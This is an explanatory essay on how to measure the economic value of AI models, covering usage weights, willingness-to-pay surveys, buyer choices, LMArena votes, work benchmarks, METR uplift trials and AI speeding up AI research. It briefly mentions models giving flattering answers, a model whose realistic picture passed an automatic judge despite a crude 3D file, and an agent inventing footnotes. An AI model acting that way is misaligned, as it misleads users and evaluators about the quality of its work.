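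Mercor's choices are unlikely to be the only reason for the uneven coverage. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the academic project whose matching method Mercor followed, found that benchmarks for AI agents focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

### When use is a poor guide to value

People use AI mainly for things it can already do. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) shows that the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. Weights based on March usage would have undervalued this improvement, which people evidently wanted.

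A new use has no past weight. If the old model failed at every research problem, so that nobody asked it to solve one, a rise in success from 0% to 60% would add nothing to an index with base-period weights. Later-period weights would include the gain, but only once people had discovered the new ability, which can take a while. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days.

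Weighting tasks by working hours partly solves this problem, because a task that takes up people's time has a weight before AI can do any of it. An index could combine a map like Mercor's with better test coverage to show progress on work that AI might take over. But it would leave out work that nobody does yet because it is too expensive without AI, as well as personal use, which makes up about two-thirds of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts.

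Time spent with AI is a particularly bad weight because AI saves time. If a better model cuts a user's task from 30 minutes to 5, that task loses five-sixths of its weight. Counting messages causes a similar problem. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The chat would get 13 times the weight for the same kind of result.

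Token use tracks value somewhat better, since conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens.

Even within one profession, the tasks people use AI for most may not be the ones that matter most to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions found data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. They may ask for less help with ideas because models are worse at them, but an index weighted by sessions would still count an improvement in data analysis as a bigger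 advance than a similar improvement in generating hypotheses.

Rare uses can also be worth more than all the common ones together. On the original basket of 90 everyday questions and 10 research problems, the new model correctly answers 2.7 more everyday questions and 3 more research problems. If a correct everyday answer is worth $1 and a correct research answer $20, the gains are worth $2.70 and $60, so the research problems account for 96% of the added value while making up a tenth of the basket.

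Cowen's preferred weights would reflect that difference, as long as the person asking the question also gets the benefit. If a biologist's question leads to a new treatment, most of the benefit goes to patients who may never have used the model, and the amount she would pay for the answer may reflect little of it. Cowen also wants to keep the hard tests because many of the world's important problems, including those in the biosciences, are hard.

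## What a better model is worth to its users

Cowen would weight each use of AI by what people would pay for it, but neither a service's price nor its seller's revenue measures that amount. Suppose a translator pays an AI company per document. Her willingness to pay is the most she would pay for a month's use, and her consumer surplus is that amount minus her actual bill for the month.

| | Price per document | Documents per month | Company's revenue | Willingness to pay | Consumer surplus |
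|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 cents | 200 | $20 | $70 | $50 |
| Better model, same price | 10 cents | 200 | $20 | $90 | $70 |
| Better model, half the price | 5 cents | 500 | $25 | $110 | $85 |

The better model is worth $20 a month more to a user who translates documents, but at first the price and the revenue stay the same. When the price halves, she finds 300 more documents worth translating, so revenue rises by a quarter.

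### The premium for the best model

Suppose the best model is worth $90 a month to a user, and a rival sells one at the same price that is worth $80 a month to her. The seller of the best model can charge her at most $10 a month more than the rival before she switches. This premium measures the best model's lead over the next best one, but leaves out the $80 of value she could get from either company.

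A year later, both models have improved and are worth $120 and $118 a month to her. AI is now worth $30 more to her, but the premium has fallen from $10 to $2. If the rival had gone out of business instead, the seller could have charged almost the full $90 for a model that hadn't changed. So Zhu's finding that the premium for more capable models has shrunk may just mean that competitors have caught up, not that buyers care less about capability.

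### Paying people to give up a service

Economists can measure the total value of a service by offering people money to do without it. The least a person would take, their willingness to accept, is usually higher than their willingness to pay, partly because people can't pay more than they have. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, points out that someone who gives up a paid service also saves its price, so the amount they ask for equals their consumer surplus. If the better model still cost $20, the translator would lose $90 of value by giving it up but save the $20, so $70 would make up for the loss.

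*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses such experiments to add the benefits of new and free goods to economic statistics. The 2023 manuscript describes one with 2,885 Facebook users in the US. Each user received a single offer, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. The researchers told participants they would carry out the choice of one person in 200, and they checked online whether those people stayed away. The median user wanted $42.17, while more than a fifth wanted over $1,000.

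To value smartphone cameras, the researchers ran a lottery in a Dutch laboratory. Participants named the smallest sum they would take to go without their camera for a month, and the researchers then drew a price at random. If the price was higher than a participant's sum, they received that price and gave up the camera. Participants therefore did best by naming their true sum. Someone who needs €60 but asks for €100 would miss a payment they wanted if the price is €80. If they ask for only €20, they may have to give up the camera for €30.

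The manuscript also shows how GDP and consumer surplus can move in opposite directions. If people stop buying a $200 camera because their new phone includes one at no extra cost, spending falls by $200 and consumer surplus rises by $200. A free chatbot that replaces a paid grammar checker would have a similar effect.

### What generative AI is worth

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked AI users in the US a similar question, but without real payments. The respondents came from an online panel and matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

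share who accept = σ(a + b ln p)

Here p is the amount offered, σ is again the logistic function, and a and b are the values that fit the answers best. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. To get the average, the researchers add up the share who would refuse at every amount up to $500. For example, if 30% of users required $100 and the rest would accept almost any amount, the average would be about $30.

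| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average value times the number of users times 12. About $31 billion of the $56 billion increase comes from the higher average value for the original number of users, and about $19 billion from new users at the old average. The rest comes from the two changes together. Collis's earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024 also used an average of $98, so it differs from the 2025 figure only because the number of users changed.

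In the newest survey, from July 2026, the surplus was $183 billion a year. Nguyen reports that the average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users. Newcomers may use AI less and pull the average down, so the fall doesn't mean AI had become less useful to anyone. Between the first two surveys, the number of users rose by 17%. If the newcomers got nothing from AI, its value to existing users must have risen by 48% rather than 27%.

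Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. Even if all of that revenue came from Americans, users would have gained far more than the companies earned from them.

The size of the surplus is uncertain, however, because a small group of users accounts for much of it. About 12% of respondents refused to give up AI tools for a month even for $500. If each of them valued AI at exactly $500, they would contribute $60 to the average of $124.50. If half of them would also have refused $1,000, raising the survey's limit to $1,000 would add at least another $30 to the average. The typical user would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11. People can also answer carelessly when the choice is hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this bias is probably similar in every survey, which would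 make changes between surveys more reliable than the estimate from any one survey.

These surveys measure the value of having AI at all. The average answer can rise because models improve, but also because people find new uses or the apps get better. To isolate the value of a better model, researchers could ask users how much they would want to be paid to go back to last year's models for a month.

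### What buyers choose

Business customers make a similar choice when they decide which model to use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied these choices with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The data cover firms and developers that buy tokens for their own software, and the OpenRouter customers are disproportionately start-ups.

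Models with similar scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index differed in price by a factor of up to 100. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score, yet the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at about 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December. The closed models may have strengths that the benchmarks don't measure, or buyers may be paying for a trusted brand, privacy and customer support. In either case, two models with the same score can be worth very different amounts to buyers.

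Buyers switch quickly when they see a reason to. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models lost hardly any customers. Claude 4 Sonnet later took much of the demand for 3.7 in the same way, but many customers stayed with 3.7 even though the two models cost nearly the same. For those customers, the new model was either no better or not worth the trouble of switching.

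In December 2025, about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less on the index, though the best available model scored over 0.7. Users' choices between models put limits on what extra quality is worth to them. If a firm chooses a weaker model at 0.2 cents per task over the best one at 2 cents, and knows how well both work, the better results are worth less than 1.8 cents per task to it. If it chooses the best one, they are worth at least 1.8 cents.

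These limits vary by use. Programmers chose models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text chose models with an average of 0.32. But price is a poor guide to how much is at stake. People using models for legal work paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens, while people trying to get websites to rank higher in search results paid $1.40.

As prices fell, buyers on average chose better models instead of paying less per token. Over 2025, the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant, while the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

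Price cuts alone seem to have had a modest short-run effect on total demand. When a company selling access to an open-weight model cut its price by 1%, it sold about 1.1% more tokens. Some of these extra sales must have been taken from other companies selling the same model, partly because OpenRouter can automatically send requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect a 1% price cut to raise total use by less than 1.1%, at least until firms have had time to find new uses for AI.

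### Head-to-head votes

People who pay nothing can still show which model they prefer. On LMArena, they vote between two answers to their own prompt without knowing which models wrote them, and the site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings.

A vote shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose model A gives slightly nicer answers than model B to 90 out of 100 prompts, each worth 1 cent more to the user. On the other 10, B's answers each save the user $10 more than A's. A wins 90% of the votes, a lead of 382 Elo points, but B is worth $99.10 more to the user over the 100 prompts.

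Easy prompts can make a big improvement look small. Suppose an old and a new model do equally well on 80% of prompts and split those votes evenly, while the new model wins every vote on the other 20%. The new model gets 60% of the votes, a lead of only about 70 Elo points, even if it can do tasks the old model couldn't.

People who vote on models' answers can only reward qualities they notice. They can see whether an answer is clear and confident, but not whether a program will fail next week. They may also prefer an answer that flatters them. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* warns that companies can game both votes and benchmarks, though both still correlate with real-world use.

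### Why GPT-5 seemed like a small step

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it ranked first in every category on LMArena, but many people were disappointed. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quotes headlines from New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times suggesting that progress was slowing or might be. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step before it.

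Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less because many more notable models came out in between, including GPT-4o and o3. Someone who had been using o3 the day before would naturally compare GPT-5 with o3. The names also made the step harder to notice. Understanding AI argues that the big jump came with the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and that OpenAI should probably have called that model GPT-5.

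OpenAI released GPT-5 in a fast version and a slower reasoning version, so users didn't all get the same model. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the reasoning version was a substantial upgrade over o3, but the fast one was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. Many users may also have asked questions that GPT-4 already answered well, in which case even a much more capable model could hardly impress them.

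Others think GPT-5 really was a smaller step than GPT-4. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* points out that OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3, while GPT-5 wasn't a major scale-up from GPT-4.5. But the computing power used in training is a poor measure of results. GPT-4.5 took much more to train than GPT-4 but performed disappointingly, whereas o1 improved a lot by reasoning for longer.

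Finally, the estimate of "twice as large" may be wrong. Ho and colleagues warn that they had few benchmark scores for the earliest models. Lewis also argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the assumed curve determines the scale's spacing. If so, we have no reason to expect that spacing to match people's impressions.

The frequent releases convincingly explain the disappointment at launch, but not why someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would see little difference. Easy questions and the weaker fast version could explain that. Researchers could test this by showing people unlabeled answers from GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to their own questions and asking how much they would pay for each improvement. If people would pay more for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the releases in between probably hid its size.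 If they would pay more only on hard questions, everyday questions had become too easy to show the improvement.

### Is money the least bad unit?

Lewis argues for using money as a measure because it captures something people care about. Nobody knows whether to worry about an ECI score of 300, but it's obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter. The amount people would pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the new model is.

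Money also has equal steps and a true zero, so a researcher can add up the benefits of different uses without choosing weights. If a better model is worth $5 more to someone for contracts and $3 more for recipes, the upgrade is worth $8 to them.

However, a dollar doesn't mean the same to everyone. Suppose an upgrade saves two people five hours of work a month. One earns $100 an hour and would pay up to $500 for it, while the other earns $5 an hour and would pay up to $25. Adding these amounts gives the first person's time 20 times as much weight. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, users with higher incomes were somewhat less willing to give up AI, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for how people used it. So the distortion may be fairly small among American users, but it could be much larger in a comparison between rich and poor countries.

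Prices and revenue don't capture the value of free use, and about three-quarters of the survey's respondents had no paid subscription. Choice experiments include free users, so the objection that free use doesn't show up in money is an argument for using surplus rather than revenue.

A more serious problem is that people can report only how useful they think AI is to them. If a programmer believes AI saves her ten hours a month when it saves her none, she will ask to be compensated for ten hours. People can also overlook real benefits, especially when AI works in the background of a search engine or a customer service system. Someone who uses a chatbot compulsively might demand a large sum to give it up even if they would be better off without it.

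Surplus also leaves out effects on other people. A fraudster may put a high value on a model that writes convincing emails, and his victims' losses don't reduce that figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate isn't a full analysis of welfare, since it excludes companies' profits and wider effects such as a loss of expertise or faster scientific discovery.

Even ordinary competition can inflate the total. Suppose two freelancers bid for the same jobs. Each would want $200 a month to give up AI while the other kept using it, because she would lose most of her work. If both had to give it up, they would share the jobs as before, and each might want only $20 for the extra effort. Their answers to a survey that asked them separately would add up to $400 a month, although together they would give up AI for $40. Neither figure includes the loss to their clients, who might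 get worse or more expensive work without AI.

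## Completed work and time saved

Surveys of willingness to pay record what people think AI is worth to them. Researchers have also tried to measure the work that gets done with it. Some give an AI system a whole piece of work and check whether the result meets a professional standard. Others measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI and without it. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, it may save a designer hours on each project even if it can't finish any of them alone. Another model may finish half the projects but save her no time, if finding the finished ones takes her as long as doing them herself would have.

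### Three tests of finished work

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval*, drawing on their own work in 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a client's quote from a spreadsheet of prices. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without being told which is which. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A comparison takes more than an hour, and two experts agree on the result only 71% of the time.

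*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on Upwork, including product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

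*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Mercor that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days acting out a client project, producing an average of 166 emails, spreadsheets, drafts and other files per project. These files became the model's working environment. The model gets a task such as calculating a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a particular valuation and set of accounts. Another language model checks the answer against up to ten requirements, and the answer must meet all of them.

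| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts wrote them for simulated projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours | 1.8 hours (estimate) |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Evaluators compare AI and human work | A language model checks a list |
| What the score means | Share of comparisons the AI wins or ties | Share of projects a client would accept | Chance that one attempt meets every requirement |
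| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |
| Later score | 83% (March) | 41.3% (November) | 49.6% (June) |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. Models did far better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on Mercor's two-hour ones, so the time a task takes a human doesn't explain the differences between the scores. GDPval supplies only the information a task needs, whereas Mercor's folders are full of irrelevant files. Mercor's experts also tested draft tasks on leading models, then made the tasks harder. Tasks in the Remote Labor Index mostly require images, video and audio, which models handle less well than text. None of the three scores therefore measures the share of all office work that AI can do.

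### How fast the scores have risen

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard run by the center's partner, Scale Labs, with 21.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% in November.

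Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software that designers use. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, though. In the July round, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, although it also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

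Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists APEX-Agents results by field as of June. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% in banking, 55.5% in consulting and 36.4% in law. Each field has 160 tasks, so the model's overall score was the average of the three, 49.6%, about twice the best score at the benchmark's launch in January. These figures also depend on the set-up. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how agents use software, states that its own APEX-Agents scores aren't comparable with Mercor's, which come from models set to reason as long as possible.

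GDPval has less room left. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A single-attempt score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. When APEX-Agents came out, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the tasks on an average attempt and 40% at least once in eight attempts, but only 11% in all eight. Users who can recognise a correct answer could get close to the 40% by trying repeatedly, but those who have to trust the first answer can rely on the model only for tasks in the 11%, and may not know which those are.

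### What the graders can and can't detect

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is limited evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

Language models can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched the human one. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.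 The automatic judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can be used to compare them, but it can't reliably measure how much work they can finish.

The same team tried to calculate time horizons from these projects, as METR does for software tasks, but the method didn't fit because models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. Models can finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A time horizon of a working week in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a week's work in any other job.

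All three tests also give the model a complete brief and one chance to respond. When OpenAI removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, performance dropped. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer describes giving AI tasks from his job. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments on a draft article and still found it easier to start from scratch. Copying a finished article into two publishing systems, which takes him about two hours, went worse because the agent he used invented the footnotes. That was in February 2026, and newer models may well manage the copying, but no benchmark measures whether they know how he likes his articles written.

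Brand and Burnham still expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

### Why a price tag doesn't make a score economic

GDPval assigns each task a dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage in that occupation. A seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. The score, however, is a percentage of comparisons, not dollars, and the tasks represent only the self-contained computer work in these jobs. So although the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, a score of 74% doesn't show that AI can do work worth $2.2 trillion.

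The $350 is also the cost of the work, which can differ widely from its value. A quote that wins a contract may be worth thousands of dollars to the firm, and a report that nobody reads is worth nothing, even if both took seven hours. If AI could do the task for $5, competition would probably push its price well below $350, and still counting each completed task as $350 of output would repeat the mistake of valuing today's AI answers at 2023 prices.

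The Remote Labor Index values each project at what the original work cost, which is closer to a market price. Counting dollars instead of projects changes the ranking. GPT-5 completed four projects worth $1,180 in total, while Grok 4 completed five worth $858. The leader, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the $143,991 available, because it succeeded on cheap ones. A model that completed just one of the projects costing more than $10,000 would have earned over five times as much as Manus.

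Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) / Σ human cost

If the AI fails at a project, the AI's cost counts as infinite, so the calculation uses the human cost. Suppose a client has 100 projects that cost $200 each (the median in the index), and AI completes 20 of them for $50 each. The client saves $150 on each of the 20, or $3,000 out of $20,000, so autoflation is 15%.

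In practice, the client doesn't know in advance which projects the AI can do. Trying it on all 100 costs $5,000, and paying people for the 80 failures costs $16,000. The total of $21,000 is $1,000 more than paying people for every project, even before counting the time spent checking. With 41 successes, the total would be $16,800, a saving of 16%, whereas autoflation would be 31%. As with the accountant's reports, AI is worth trying on projects this cheap only when it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. If an attempt does cost $50, the leading models have passed that point only recently.

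### METR's trial with experienced developers

Most people who use AI at work don't hand whole projects over to it. To find out whether it helps them, researchers have to compare the same kind of work with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years.

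The developers listed tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The tasks took about two hours on average. The developers earned $150 an hour from METR and recorded their screens as they worked. On the tasks that allowed AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

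Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers a 38% reduction.

The trial is strong evidence about this group because the same people did both kinds of task and each task's kind was chosen at random. It doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. These developers knew their code extremely well, so the AI had less to offer them. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half had never used Cursor. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* analysed trials with 4,867 developers at three companies and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers.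 But the paper measured output by counting finished pieces of code, and that count can increase because people split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers' mistaken belief may be the more lasting result. AI can make work feel easier without making it faster, for example because waiting for an answer is less tiring than writing code. People who report time savings in a survey could be making the same mistake, and nobody checked by randomly assigning which of their tasks used AI.

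### The follow-up, and the tasks that went missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. It published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower), but both intervals include zero effect.

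METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour may have discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the other five, the true saving is 25%. If she submits only the five that AI doesn't help with, the trial finds no saving.

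Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on each task. If a developer starts an agent on one bug, fixes another bug herself and then reviews the agent's work, the two tasks overlap, and adding up their durations counts the shared time twice.

METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but said its data were only weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025, and there is no equally reliable newer estimate.

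### Trials in other occupations

Doctors spend a lot of time writing notes, and medical software logs how long they take, so researchers don't have to rely on doctors' memories. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI systems that draft a note from a recording of the visit, or to a control group that used neither. One system reduced the time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. The two systems did much the same job, so the time saved depends on the product even within one occupation.

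Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly gave about half of some 7,000 office workers an AI assistant built into their email and document software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. But the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of other work people did. Some of the saving came from working less in the evening, which benefits workers but would not show up in a measure of their firm's output.

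Scientists report much larger savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, so they could be as wrong as METR's developers were. The growing backlog is harder to explain as wishful thinking, and it suggests the time savings came mostly before the laboratory stage. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test five. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by 15 a month instead of 5, and the laboratory still tests five. It produces more findings only if AI also helps it choose better ideas or run its experiments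 faster. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

### From the task to the firm

When AI saves time on a task, the firm's financial results improve by a smaller proportion. One reason is that the task is only part of the job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession and the rest on meetings, messages, administration and similar work. If AI halved the time spent on core activities and changed nothing else, it would free less than a quarter of the week.

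It also matters what people do with the time they save. They may produce more, improve the quality of their work, take on tasks that weren't worth doing before, or go home earlier. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were common, and don't show whether the workers produced more in the same hours for the same pay.

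Most executives also report little effect from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers are opinions too, and an executive may not notice a small gain spread across many departments.

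Work can also move outside the firm or change its form. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The projects in the Remote Labor Index date from before this shift. A model could therefore complete a growing share of that fixed set while clients pay freelancers for new work that the index doesn't include.

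### From the firm to the economy

Many firms and workers still use AI rarely or not at all. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, compares surveys with very different results. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey put the share at 88% a few months earlier. McKinsey's sample contains many more large corporations than the Census Bureau's. Among US workers, half had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily.

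If each of those daily users saved seven hours of a 40-hour week, as the scientists say they do, the total would be about 2.3% of all working hours. This would raise output per hour by about 2.3% if people used all the saved time to produce more of what GDP counts. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.8 percentage points a year. A gain of that size would be valuable but hard to separate from other changes in productivity growth.

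Soto and colleagues found in July 2026 that labour productivity had grown faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, such as finance and information. But the trends had stayed fairly steady, so AI probably didn't cause the difference. They take this as a sign that gains on individual tasks aren't adding up to aggregate gains. Furman raised similar doubts in November 2026.

The statistics can also miss gains. If a translation agency uses AI to halve its prices and translates twice as many documents, its revenue stays the same. Its measured output then grows only if the price index reflects the lower prices.

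Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment in occupations exposed to AI has differed only modestly from employment elsewhere since ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of its sample, employment in the most and least exposed occupations has diverged noticeably. This could mean AI does work that firms used to give to beginners. But employment doesn't measure productivity, because a firm can also hire fewer people when it has fewer orders.

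Baily and colleagues expect the gains to come later and to last. They argue that a single invention raises growth only while people are adopting it. Generative AI could raise growth for longer if it keeps improving, leads to further inventions and makes research more efficient. They find suggestive evidence for all of this, including the rapid spread of AI among programmers.

The delay argument is plausible but hard to test now, because small effects today are consistent with both large gains later and no large gains at all. If the gains are only delayed, though, firms that adopted AI early and reorganised their work should already be outperforming similar firms that didn't. If even those early adopters show no gain after several years, delay is a poor explanation for the small effects.

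### Why uplift trials date quickly

A trial measures a particular AI system used by particular people, and both change before the results come out. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that an AI assistant helped customer service agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, but the agents used it in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. METR's first trial used models from early 2025. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose 16-fold in roughly the year after the index came out.

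Users also get better at working with AI. A trial lasting a few weeks includes the time people spend learning a new system but few of the later benefits. But people may try harder at first because the system is new or researchers are watching.

Repeating the trial is becoming harder because it needs people who are willing to work without AI, and METR found that those who benefit most are the least willing. Even with a perfect control group, comparing work with and without AI would become less relevant to a firm that already uses AI everywhere and wants to know whether the next model is worth buying.

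Such a firm could instead give the new model to a random half of its teams for two months while the others keep the old one. Few people would refuse to take part, and the result would show how much more useful one model is than the other. The firm would have to count finished work that customers or colleagues accepted, rather than hours per task, since those hours are hard to define when agents work in parallel. Teams with the better model might also take on harder work, so the firm would need to give both groups some of the same jobs. Two months might also be too short to show a benefit that depends on reorganising the work around the new model.

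## How much AI speeds up AI research

A law firm that saves time with a new model finishes its contracts sooner, but if the model saves time at the company that built it, the next model may come out sooner, and everyone else would have less time to prepare for it.

Suppose a model that could do serious damage is 24 months away at the current pace, and safety researchers and regulators need 18 months to get ready for it. They have six months to spare. If the pace doubles, the model arrives after 12 months, when they still have six months of work left. Parliaments are unlikely to pass laws twice as fast, but AI may speed up safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives this as one reason to automate research, though it adds that the company can't assume safety will keep pace.

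*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Partial automation could matter well before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking this possibility.

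### From lines of code to the pace of progress

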